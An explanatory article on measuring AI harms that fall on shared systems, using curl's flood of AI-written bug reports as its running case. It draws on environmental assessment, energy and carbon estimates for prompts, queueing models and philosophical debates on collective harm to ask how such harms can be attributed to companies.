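# Measuring AI harms that fall on shared systems rather than identifiable individuals

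## What is a harm to a shared system?

A shared system is a resource or structure that many people depend on and no single user owns, such as a power grid, an open encyclopedia or a market. Artificial intelligence (AI) can damage a shared system without injuring any particular person. It may lower the quality of what the system provides or wear out the people who keep it running. Such damage is easy to describe but hard to measure, because research on AI harm mostly starts from a victim and an incident.

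A small and unusually well-documented case comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations by its founder's estimate. Anyone may report a suspected security flaw to its developers. In *Death by a thousand slops*, the founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", worthless text from a language model, and that only about 5% had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of labour in total. Only Stenberg works on curl full time, and some of the others may have three hours a week for it. The team had received eight bad reports in the week before the post.

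No single one of those reports does enough harm to be worth recording. A bad one wastes an afternoon, and Stenberg thought many senders sincerely believed they were helping. Together, the reports take up time the team would spend fixing real flaws. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports because there was too much slop, according to the Linux news site LWN.

Good reports can also do harm. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one per day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and their quality was higher than ever. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost every working day on them and worrying about the rest of the team. The reports also made curl safer, since each confirmed flaw led to a fix. Anyone measuring the harm therefore has to specify first whether they are measuring the strain on reviewers or the effect on the code.

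### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) sorts AI harms by whose interests they damage. If a facial recognition system works badly on people of colour and its use leads to wrongful discrimination against one person, that is an individual harm. The sum of such harms across the group is a collective harm. A societal harm damages an interest held by society at large, which goes beyond the sum of individual and collective interests. In this case, everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha's other examples are targeted political manipulation, which damages the democratic process as well as the voters it reaches, and opaque decision software in public offices, which can erode the rule of law even for people who never go to court.

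The curl case fits this scheme only partly. The tired reviewers are individuals with names, while the weakening of software that nearly everyone runs looks more like the third type. But Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and it is not obvious that well-meaning people who send a free project a bug report are wronging anyone. A looser term helps here. A diffuse harm is damage that spreads so widely, or builds from so many small contributions, that no single victim or act accounts for it. Some diffuse harms are societal in Smuha's sense. Others, such as a slightly higher electricity bill for ten million households, are just very long sums. The difference matters for measurement, because one can add up bills, whereas an interest that exceeds the sum of its parts needs an indicator of its own. (Systemic risk is a separate idea, the risk that trouble in one part of a connected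 system spreads and impairs the whole, though EU AI law gives the term its own definition.)

Smuha identifies three obstacles that can keep affected people from complaining about a societal harm. In the knowledge gap problem, they may not know about the harm or be able to prove its cause. In the threshold problem, each person's share of the harm may be too small to justify the expense of a challenge. In the egocentrism problem, they may have consented to the practice in return for a personal benefit, although their consent does not protect third parties. Societal harm also tends to appear late and to result from repeated acts rather than a single one. Responsibility for it is spread across the components of a system, the people inside the organisation that uses it, and the many organisations that use similar systems.

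Pollution has most of these features, and lawmakers have regulated it for decades. Smuha draws on three mechanisms in EU environmental law that don't require proof of injury to any individual. Developers of large projects must assess environmental effects beforehand and let the public comment. A standing body, the European Environment Agency, gathers and publishes independent data. Members of the public have rights to see environmental information, take part in decisions and challenge unlawful ones. Smuha proposes counterparts for AI but concedes that the analogy is weak in one respect, because instruments can detect an oil spill or dirty air much more easily than an erosion of the rule of law. To address this, Smuha suggests breaking abstract interests into concrete components and tracking those, as the World Justice Project does in its index of the rule of law. That seems workable, though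 the results will depend partly on which components are chosen.

### Costs, commons and baselines

Economists have long studied similar harms as externalities, which are costs that an activity places on others and that its price does not include. Sending curl a machine-written report takes the sender almost no effort but takes up hours of the reviewers' time. One standard response is to make the sender bear some of that cost. Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee for each report, but he thought this would be a hostile step for an open project, and curl had no means of collecting the money.

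A commons is a resource open to many users that can deteriorate through use or lack of upkeep. A resource is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a fishery, and non-rival if any number of people can use it without depleting it, as with a published theorem. Curl's code is non-rival because one more installation takes nothing from the others, but its reviewers' attention is rival. Many digital commons are non-rival products that depend on rival labour, so AI can degrade them by using up that labour without depleting the product itself. AI can also damage a non-rival resource by adding to it, as when false articles enter an encyclopedia.

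A shared system's stock is also distinct from the flow that renews it. The stock is what exists at a given moment, and next year's stock equals this year's plus renewal minus losses. A fishery can survive a bad season if enough breeding fish remain, but it may not survive a smaller catch that removes the breeders. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/CE of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), on environmental liability, requires assessments of harm to habitats and species to consider both the services these provide and their "capacity for natural regeneration".

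For curl, the stock is a handful of experienced people willing to keep working on the project, and there is some evidence about how it renews. The project accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, recounts that the maintainers felt relief within days, returned to neglected parts of the code, and afterwards reduced the backlog of other work to its usual size. This is one team's impression of one month, but it suggests that the volume of reports had depleted their capacity without destroying it.

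Any claim that AI has damaged a system also needs a baseline, an estimate of the system's state without the AI activity. The European Union directive defines the baseline for natural resources as the condition "that would have existed had the environmental damage not occurred". This counterfactual can differ from the system's actual condition in an earlier year, but people who measure harm often confuse the two. For example, the rise in curl's reports since 2024 equals AI's contribution only if reports would otherwise have stayed level.

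The estimated harm depends heavily on which reports are attributed to AI. In 2025, Curl received about two reports a week. If AI was behind only the 20% that the team recognised as slop, it took up roughly 0.6 to 5 hours of the team's time a week. The team suspected that AI was behind many of the other bad reports too, but couldn't tell. If it was behind every report that did not describe a genuine vulnerability, it took up about 3 to 23 hours a week. The second estimate is almost five times the first, and neither accounts for the bad reports people would have sent without AI.

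### Why existing records miss these harms

Most public knowledge of AI harm comes from incident databases, which collect news stories and other public reports. Databases that draw on news favour acute, dramatic events reported in English over chronic and diffuse ones. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents also mixes how readily people report, how widely AI is used, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately, but this still requires a harm that can be counted, and even then the count is uncertain. In their test case, on chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm, twelve entries for 2025 translated into between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because one entry may represent a single conversation or thousands.

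Research on children and AI has the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone would report, so its figures probably understate them.

Scoring the incidents for severity does not help much. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate every entry in the AI Incident Database, the best known of these collections, on five levels in each of 13 categories of harm. According to the tracker, scoring each incident separately misses damage that accumulates gradually, for example when AI displaces workers. A single worthless bug report would presumably score "Negligible", the lowest level, and so would each of a thousand such reports, whatever their combined effect.

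The definition of AI harm used by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) excludes most diffuse harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out its four required elements: an entity, a harm that it suffered or might have suffered, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The entity can be infrastructure or the natural environment as well as a person, so a power grid could count as the victim. Most diffuse harm fails on the link, because CSET requires a clear chain of events and harm that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. Removing any one report from curl's queue would leave the reviewers just as tired, so each report fails the test, although all of them together might pass it. The requirement is sensible for its purpose, which is to let different analysts code the same incident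 in the same way. Hoffmann and Frase left the severity and spread of harm to later work.

Company disclosures have the same gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In one missed case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm that falls on everyone seldom becomes a financial risk because it leaves nobody in particular to sue or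 demand a refund. Matching by broader risk categories reduces the share of all incidents whose risk the company never disclosed from 50% to 42%. These figures cover only harms already recorded in a database. *Collective Societal Risks*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes a similar gap in EU rules that focus on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

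Measures used to test AI systems directly cover only some harms to shared systems. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output, with some overlap, and about 90% concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The review linked 205 measures to social system harm, but all of them deal with loss of information or environmental damage, and none measures cultural, economic or political effects. Many of the information-loss measures test whether users can understand a model's explanations. The review also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Its database search ended in August 2023, so newer work may have filled some of these gaps.

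Developers also intervene on the model and its outputs, chiefly through alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour toward chosen preferences or principles after it has learned from general data. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to score well by that prediction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and adjusts the main one so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. In a third method, developers write down principles and have a model criticise or rank answers by them. All three methods typically judge one answer or one conversation at a time, so someone comparing two drafts of a bug report to curl does not see the project's queue of reports or the other senders.

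### Three difficulties of detection

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains in general terms why slow harms escape notice. It is about people who repeatedly use AI, mainly chatbots, rather than shared systems, but the difficulties it identifies apply to shared systems too.

Harms to shared systems can be hard to see. An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual change in how much people rely on an assistant leaves no comparable trace. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) add that some failures weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them. Curl is a fair example, since its reviewers are the ones who find the flaws.

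The second problem is attributing a harm to its cause. Someone who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be lonelier because of it, or may have turned to it out of loneliness. Li and colleagues cite a four-week randomised study in which the assigned styles of chatbot use had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, although people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. The amount of use was not randomised, so the study cannot show which came first. When the harm is to a shared system, many companies also contribute to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is distributed among developers, application builders, deployers and users. Environmental law has the same limit, and the preamble to the European Union directive accepts that liability works only where there are one or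 more identifiable polluters.

The third difficulty is measurement. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average over everyone can hide a group that is badly off. Some shared systems are easier to study than people, because power grids have meters and the curl software project has a log of every report, but there is no similar record of a user's independence of judgement.

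Li and colleagues write that a risk may be present even if the harm is hard to detect. They add that a change is not a harm merely because it came after AI, and that anyone who alleges a harm must name the adverse outcome and examine its relation to AI use.

Researchers have come closest to measuring harms to shared systems in four areas: the online commons of volunteer-run sites and software, the data developers use to train new models, the growing similarity of model outputs and its effects on markets, and physical infrastructure, especially electricity grids.

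## What can environmental assessment contribute?

Environmental assessors have long had to measure damage that no single victim could prove, and many of them start by tracing a chain of cause and effect. The European Environment Agency's *Environmental indicators* (1999) divides this chain into five links: driving forces, pressure, state, impact and response. An activity puts pressure on a system, the pressure changes the system's state, and the new state causes a loss, to which society may respond. With climate change, for example, people burn fuel and emit carbon dioxide, the gas builds up in the atmosphere and warms the planet, and then harvests fail or towns flood.

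The same links fit harms from AI, though some are much easier to fill in than others.

| Link | Bug reports to curl | An open encyclopedia | A power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | People use language models to find flaws and write reports | People ask a chatbot instead of visiting, or post machine-written articles | Companies train and run models |
| Pressure | Reports per month, and review hours per report | Lost visits; false articles per month | Electricity demand, especially at peak hours |
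| State | Backlog; number of experienced reviewers | Number of active editors; accuracy of articles | Spare capacity |
| Loss | Flaws that stay open longer | Readers who come away misinformed | Higher bills; power cuts |

The chain is mainly useful for checking which link a figure measures. Most published figures on AI's environmental footprint measure pressures, and a pressure can rise without causing any loss. Curl could receive twice as many reports without harm if its reviewers had time to spare, or fall behind on a constant number if one of them left. Responses can also affect the pressure being measured. Once curl had stopped paying for reports, the number arriving no longer showed how many it would have received if the rewards had continued.

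### The footprint of one answer

Life-cycle assessment is the standard way to add up the environmental pressures a product causes, from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should apply it to models. An assessor first chooses a functional unit, the amount of service the figures describe, such as one chatbot answer. The assessor then sets the system boundary, which defines the processes to count. The chips that produce the answer fall inside it, but assessors differ over whether to include the spare machines kept ready for busy hours, the factory that made the chips, and the user's phone. Finally, the assessor lists the resources used and emissions released within the boundary, converts them into impacts such as warming or water depletion, and checks how much the result depends on weak data.

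Fernandez and colleagues propose a formula that divides the environmental impact of an answer into three parts. The first is the impact of running the model to produce it. The second is a share of the impact of making the hardware, in proportion to the time the answer occupies it. The third is the impact of training and earlier experiments, divided by the number of answers the model gives over its lifetime. The first part is roughly the marginal impact, meaning what one more answer adds, and the sum of all three is the average impact. Someone deciding whether to send a prompt should look at the marginal impact, because the developer has already trained the model. Estimates of AI's total impact should use the average, which includes training.

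Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives figures for both training and use. It estimates that a 400-token response from the company's assistant, perhaps 300 words, emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. It lists 20,400 tonnes for training the model Mistral Large 2, but the wording also mentions 18 months of use, so the figure may include some emissions from use. If all of it is from training, spreading it over ten billion responses adds about 2 grams to each and nearly triples the footprint. Spreading it over a trillion adds only 0.02 grams. Fernandez and colleagues found that the footprint per use of OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, also depends heavily on how many times the model is used, until that number reaches tens of billions. Developers seldom publish how often their models are used, so outsiders often can't calculate the average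 footprint.

The choice of boundary also changes the energy estimate for running a model. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them for 0.06 Wh, and idle reserve machines and overheads such as cooling for about 0.02 Wh each. When the researchers counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh estimate still excludes training, external networks and the user's device.

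A prompt's estimated carbon emissions also depend on the factor used to convert energy into carbon. Google's market-based factor, which credits the company for the clean power it buys, was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Its location-based factor, which reflects the grids where its data centres stand, was 345 grams. The electricity for the same 0.24 Wh prompt emits about 0.02 grams by the first factor and about 0.08 by the second. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the footprints of models that outsiders cannot measure directly, assumes by default that gas generators beside the data centre supply the power, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. With that factor, the estimate would be 0.15 grams.

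Google's full figure, including hardware, is 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 0.26 millilitres of water. Mistral AI's is 38 times as high for carbon and more than 170 times as high for water, at 45 millilitres. Some of the gap may be real, since the models and answer lengths differ. But Mistral AI used location-based emissions, and Google's water figure covers only on-site consumption at its data centres. Fernandez and colleagues note that omitting the water used to generate electricity has contributed to differences of orders of magnitude between published estimates.

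*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use and records what each one counts. Even after adjustment to a common boundary, estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. But five that describe a major assistant's standard model, or a typical large deployment, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, so experts disagree much less about the energy a given service uses than headlines suggest. Energy use varies far more between tasks. Bahi's reference value is 0.34 Wh for a short answer and 150 Wh for one job that a user delegates to a coding agent, about 440 times as much. The agent figure is shaky, though, because it rests on one analyst's own usage logs and on assumptions about the energy per token.

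### Small footprints and large totals

The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* notes that the reassuring figures per prompt seem hard to reconcile with AI's total electricity use. Chat alone does not explain the total. At Bahi's value, a billion short answers a day draw about 14 megawatts on average, a tiny fraction of the 64.5 gigawatts that all data centres are expected to average in 2026. But if a billion people each requested twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, they would draw about 63 gigawatts. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast.

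For a diffuse harm, the mean energy per prompt is the more useful statistic, because multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the total. Elsworth and colleagues report a median instead. They rank Google's models by average energy per prompt and give the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. This is a sensible way to describe typical use, because a few heavy prompts would distort a mean. But if the heaviest tenth of prompts used a hundred times as much energy, the total would rise sharply while the median stayed the same.

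Efficiency gains do not guarantee a smaller total either. The energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Google's electricity use still rose 37% in 2025, after a 27% rise the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its greenhouse gas emissions rose 18%, largely because of manufacturing AI hardware, which electricity per prompt does not include.

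Economists call it a rebound effect when a saving per use makes a service cheaper, so people use more of it and cancel out some of the saving. If total use of the resource ends up higher than before, they call it Jevons' paradox. Google's numbers are consistent with a rebound but don't establish one, because the company's electricity also runs search, video and cloud services, and demand for AI might have grown anyway. To show a rebound, a researcher would need to estimate how much AI people would have used at the old cost. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of published estimates, still lists empirical studies of rebound as future work.

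Cheaper computing also makes new kinds of task affordable. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that energy use per AI task is falling tenfold or more a year, while video generation, reasoning and agentic work can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. Based on Bahi's values, a user who replaces a chat answer with an agent task uses 44 times as much energy, even after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

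The choice of baseline can make the same year look good or bad. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) credits the company with avoiding 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, compared with a scenario in which it took no action. Actual emissions could still have risen. If cheaper computing caused some of the growth in computing use, a scenario that includes all of that growth but none of the efficiency gains would overstate the saving.

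### From pressure to loss

A damage function converts a level of pressure on a system into a loss. The best-known application is the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts run a model of the climate and the economy once as a baseline and once with a little extra carbon dioxide. They trace the effect of the extra carbon dioxide on concentrations, temperatures and damage, give less weight to losses further in the future, and divide the difference in damage between the two runs by the tonnes added. The result is a marginal cost, so it depends on how much warming the baseline includes.

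Monetary estimates of the climate damage from a single prompt can differ greatly. In *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, Kron (2026) estimates roughly 10 grams of emissions and 40 cents of damage per query, which implies $40,000 per tonne. Governments' estimates of the social cost of carbon are usually in the tens or hundreds of dollars per tonne. Kron instead estimates the eventual cost to all future generations, and presents the result as an order of magnitude, ranging from about one cent to $1.20. At an illustrative $200 per tonne, Google's 0.03 grams would cost $0.000006. Kron's estimate is about 67,000 times as high because its footprint is some 330 times as large and its price per tonne is 200 times as high.

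Some assessors measure environmental damage without converting it to money. *BIRDS* (2026) extends the life-cycle assessment of language models to ecosystem damage, which it expresses in species-years, the number of species lost multiplied by time.

An assessor who multiplies every unit of pressure by the same factor assumes that each unit does the same damage. This is a reasonable approximation for the carbon emitted by one prompt, which is tiny compared with the amount in the atmosphere, but it can be badly wrong for a system close to its limit.

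Suppose a team of reviewers can handle 100 reports a month. In the simplest model of a queue, the average report takes 1/(100 − arrivals) months from arrival to the end of review. At 80 arrivals a month, that is 0.05 months, or a day and a half. At 95, it is 0.2 months, or six days.

One extra report a month also lengthens every other report's wait, by about 1/(100 − arrivals)² months. At 80 arrivals a month, this is 0.0025 months for each of 80 reports, or 0.2 report-months of delay in total. At 95 arrivals, it is 0.04 months for each of 95 reports, or 3.8 report-months. An extra report therefore does 19 times as much harm to others after arrivals rise by less than a fifth.

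A language model's average carbon impact exceeds its marginal impact because the average includes a share of training, but in a crowded queue the marginal impact is larger. At 95 arrivals a month, the average report waits 0.2 months, while one additional report causes 4 months of waiting, including its own. If AI is responsible for 15 of the 95 reports, multiplying those 15 by the average wait gives 3 report-months. But without them, 16% of the total, the backlog would shrink by 79%, from 19 reports to 4. They therefore cause 15 report-months of waiting every month, five times the first estimate.

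These numbers assume a simple queue in which reports arrive at random and independently, review times vary at random around a constant average, reviewers take reports in order, nobody gives up, and the load stays steady long enough for the backlog to settle. Real reviewers can reject an obviously worthless report in minutes or move an urgent one to the front, and real reports often come in bursts. These differences change the figures, but delay still rises steeply as a team's spare time runs out. If arrivals stay at 100 or more, the backlog has no stable average and keeps growing. A charge meant to cover the harm of each report would therefore have to vary with the load.

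### Adding up the sources

Impact assessments usually examine one project at a time. Suppose two new AI tools would each lead people to send another 9 reports a month to the team in the earlier example, which already receives 80. An assessor who looks at either tool alone would find that it raises the average backlog from 4 reports to about 8, but the two tools together raise it to 49.

Cumulative-effects assessment responds to this problem by starting from the affected resource, such as a fishery or a river. Assessors set an area and a period, list the past, present and foreseeable activities that put pressure on the resource, and compare the combined effect with what the resource can bear. For curl, they would count reports from every AI tool, reports that people write unaided, and unrelated pressures such as reviewers' other jobs. This approach would suit the harms that Sweden's National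 Board of Trade described, in which each system is lawful and the damage comes from their combined effect.

It also needs information that no single developer has. A company can count its own users' requests, but it cannot see how many reports other companies' tools have helped to produce or how tired the reviewers are. Somebody has to gather this information and decide how large a combined effect is too much. The assessment still gives only the combined effect, and dividing it among companies requires other methods, such as those that climate scientists have developed for emitters.

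### Measuring damage by restoration

Habitat equivalency analysis measures lost services without pricing them, by the amount of restoration that would make up for the loss. US agencies that claim compensation for oil spills on the public's behalf used to get stuck in arguments over how much money nature is worth. Jones and DiPinto (2018) describe how regulations eased the dispute by basing claims on the cost of restoration. According to Hampton and Zafonte, equivalency analysis is now the most common method in US damage cases, and courts have endorsed it twice.

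*Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995), a guide from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), works through a hypothetical oil spill. In 2000, oil covers 20 acres of marsh and halves the density of grass shrimp, which the assessors treat as a sign of the marsh's general health. The marsh starts to recover in 2002 and returns to its baseline at the end of 2009. The assessors measure the loss in discounted service-acre-years. NOAA defines one of these as the value of everything an acre of habitat provides in a year, with later years counting for less. At a discount rate of 3%, the spill causes a loss of 55.1 discounted service-acre-years.

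The assessors then work out what a replacement would provide. A nearby site begins with a quarter of a healthy marsh's services, reaches the full level by the end of 2011 and stays there permanently. Each acre restored there gains 21.0 service-acre-years, so the polluter must restore 55.1 divided by 21.0, or 2.62 acres. This is much less than the 20 acres oiled because the damage lasts ten years, while the new marsh is permanent. About 86% of each restored acre's gain comes after 2011, so the result depends on the marsh lasting.

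A version for curl could count lost hours of expert review. The estimates for 2025 range from 0.6 to 23 hours a week, or about 30 to 1,200 hours over the year, depending on which reports one attributes to AI. Restoration would mean recruiting and training enough reviewers to supply those hours, without anyone having to price the bugs that stayed open.

NOAA attaches two conditions to the method, and both are hard to meet here. A single metric has to capture the services at both the damaged and the replacement site, but an hour of review from a recruit is not equivalent to an hour from someone who has known the code for decades. The changes also have to be small enough that each unit keeps the same value. NOAA gives salmon as a counterexample, since an extra fish is worth more after a failed harvest than in a plentiful year. An extra hour of review is likewise worth more when reviewers are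 near capacity. *Habitat and Resource Equivalency Analysis*, a critical assessment, notes that the method was conceived for fairly modest or short-lived injuries but is now used at large, complex sites, so even environmental assessors may be overextending it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Marshes can be measured in acres, power grids in watts and review teams' time in hours, but many other things that AI might damage, such as the quality of public debate, have no physical unit. An index like the one for the rule of law can stand in for a unit, but if it fell by ten points, it would still be unclear how much to restore.

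The record before the disturbance is often short as well. After an oil spill, ecologists may have earlier surveys of the same shore, or they can compare it with a similar shore that the oil missed. Chatbots reached much of the world within a few years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few websites or professions remain unaffected for comparison. Many online communities were already growing or shrinking before the release, but those trends are a weak guide to where the communities would be now without chatbots.

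The hardest gap to close is the lack of agreement on what a healthy system looks like. Local experts can agree to treat shrimp density as a sign of a marsh's health, but it is less clear how many editors an encyclopedia should have, or whether a programming forum is worse off if beginners take their easy questions to a chatbot. More data would not resolve such disagreements, because they are partly about what the system is for. In US spill cases, legally appointed trustees make these judgements on the public's behalf, but no one has that role for curl's reviewers or the readers of an online encyclopedia.

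## How can a share of a diffuse harm be assigned to one company?

Attribution means working out how much of an observed harm is due to a given technology, company or model. Suppose a volunteer-run website starts going down more often after AI companies begin sending it crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. Its owner may want to know whether the crawlers caused the extra outages and how much of the damage each company should answer for. Even good evidence that the crawlers caused the outages may not settle each company's share. Each company may be able to say, truthfully, that the site would have gone down without its crawler too, a defence that philosophers have debated for decades.

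### Contributions too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. The victim can't feel any single turn, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone perceptibly worse off.

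Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as they used to, and offers two possible explanations. One is that each torturer adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal of pain. The other is that each acts wrongly by belonging to a group that together causes severe pain. He prefers the second, since many people doubt that pain can get worse without anyone noticing.

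The appeal to groups also covers overdetermined harm, which has more causes than were needed to produce it. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shooter individually changed the outcome, but together they killed the victim. Parfit keeps bystanders out of the group by defining it as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

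*Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, by Nefsky, asks why someone who makes no difference should count as a member of the group that causes the harm. Nefsky notes that Parfit later admitted that the rules for membership excluded the acts they needed to capture. Nefsky (2016) briefly presents a different view in *Featured Philosop-her*, arguing that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as its causal role is not superfluous. This view matches how people often talk about voting or giving, but anyone dividing up damages would still need a test for which contributions were superfluous.

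Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to show that individual acts matter. If a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold, then 24 of every 25 purchases change nothing, and one leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of a purchase is one more chicken raised and killed. More generally, if *n* acts lead to a harm *B* and one unknown act triggers it, each act carries an expected harm of *B*/*n*.

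This argument needs a trigger, meaning a single act that could change what someone feels. Without one, the expected harm of each act is zero. Kagan answers that such cases always contain a trigger. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, grants that critics have found serious shortcomings in Kagan's reasoning but argues that the conclusion stands, because the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold somewhere.

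Even where a threshold exists, people often know roughly how far away it is. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. The 18,001st buyer would cause 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, but any given buyer has almost no chance of being that one. Budolfson argues that real supply chains are full of buffers like this spare stock.

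How much the buffer matters depends on how much sales vary. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one more purchase is the 18,001st is about 1 in 80 billion, and its expected effect is 0.00000006 of a shirt. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the expected effect is about 0.02 of a shirt, about 360,000 times as much. If average sales then rose to 18,000 with the same standard deviation, the expected effect would be about two shirts. An equal share of the total can therefore greatly overestimate the expected effect of one act, or underestimate it if the system is near its limit.

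In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and that when an act is less likely to cross a threshold, crossing it usually has a bigger effect. Small effects can also build up, as when slightly lower profits eventually push some ranchers out of the business. But Hedden concedes that nobody can prove in advance that an act's expected harm is large, because the size of that harm depends on the evidence about the particular system.

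Budolfson's electricity example is less convincing than the T-shirt one. Budolfson argues that switching off the lights at home has essentially no effect on generation, because producers can't detect the change. But generation has to match demand continuously, so lower demand means less energy to supply even if nobody at the power station can see the difference.

Timing is also a problem. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses Budolfson's argument that if one car trip pushes emissions past a threshold, other people's emissions would have done so a fraction of a second later. The philosopher John Broome answers that even a tiny delay can change where a storm strikes, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nefsky replies that such a change is as likely to help as to harm, although a trip could still make things worse if emissions peaked exactly at a threshold.

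A company can bring a harm forward by long enough to matter. If a data centre overloads a local grid in March, and other growth would have overloaded it in June anyway, the data centre's contribution is three months of overload, even though it was the immediate cause.

Nefsky has another objection to judging acts by expected harm. Ms. Lavish drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, while Ms. Green lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If two of their trips produce the same emissions, the expected harm is the same. If the benefits to each driver are also similar, someone using this approach must condemn both trips or neither. This is awkward when judging how people live, but less so when setting a price. A fee for sending a bug report to curl could reasonably be the same for a habitual spammer and a first-time reporter if their reports took equally long to review.

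Most of this debate is about shoppers and drivers. A large AI company contributes far more than they do, so its withdrawal is more likely to make a difference. In the queue of 95 reports a month from the previous section, removing one source of 15 reports would cut the backlog by 79%. But overdetermination is still a problem at that scale, because two large companies can each put enough pressure on a system to break it alone.

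### How much of the risk is due to AI?

Climate scientists often express causation as a fraction of attributable risk. They estimate the probability of an event with the suspected cause (p1) and without it (p0), then calculate 1 − p0/p1. Suppose a website has a 2% chance of an outage in any month without AI crawlers and an 8% chance with them. The fraction is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Over 100 months, one would expect eight outages instead of two, so the crawlers account for six of the eight, although nobody can tell which six.

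The fraction can also be a basis for payment. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) describes an early proposal under which, if global warming has tripled the risk of a flood, those who contributed to the warming would owe two-thirds of the flood's cost.

The result is sensitive to p0, the monthly chance of an outage without crawlers. If p0 were really 4%, the fraction would fall to 0.5. One website's record is rarely enough to estimate p0 reliably. With a 2% monthly chance of an outage, 78% of websites would go a year without one, and with an 8% chance, 37% would. An investigator would need many similar sites or a very long record.

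The fraction also measures only how often something happens. If crawlers made each outage last ten times as long, the fraction would still be 0.75. Callahan and Mankin think this often makes it a poor fit for human losses, because the losses from a heatwave can depend on how hot it gets and need not rise in proportion to the temperature.

When several companies are involved, their separate fractions may not add up to the total. Suppose two crawlers overload the website only when both are running. Withdrawing either one lowers the risk from 8% back to 2%, so each company has a fraction of 0.75, and together they appear to account for 150% of the risk. If either crawler is enough to overload the website by itself, withdrawing one leaves the risk at 8%, so each company has a fraction of zero.

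### From one oil company to a sum of money

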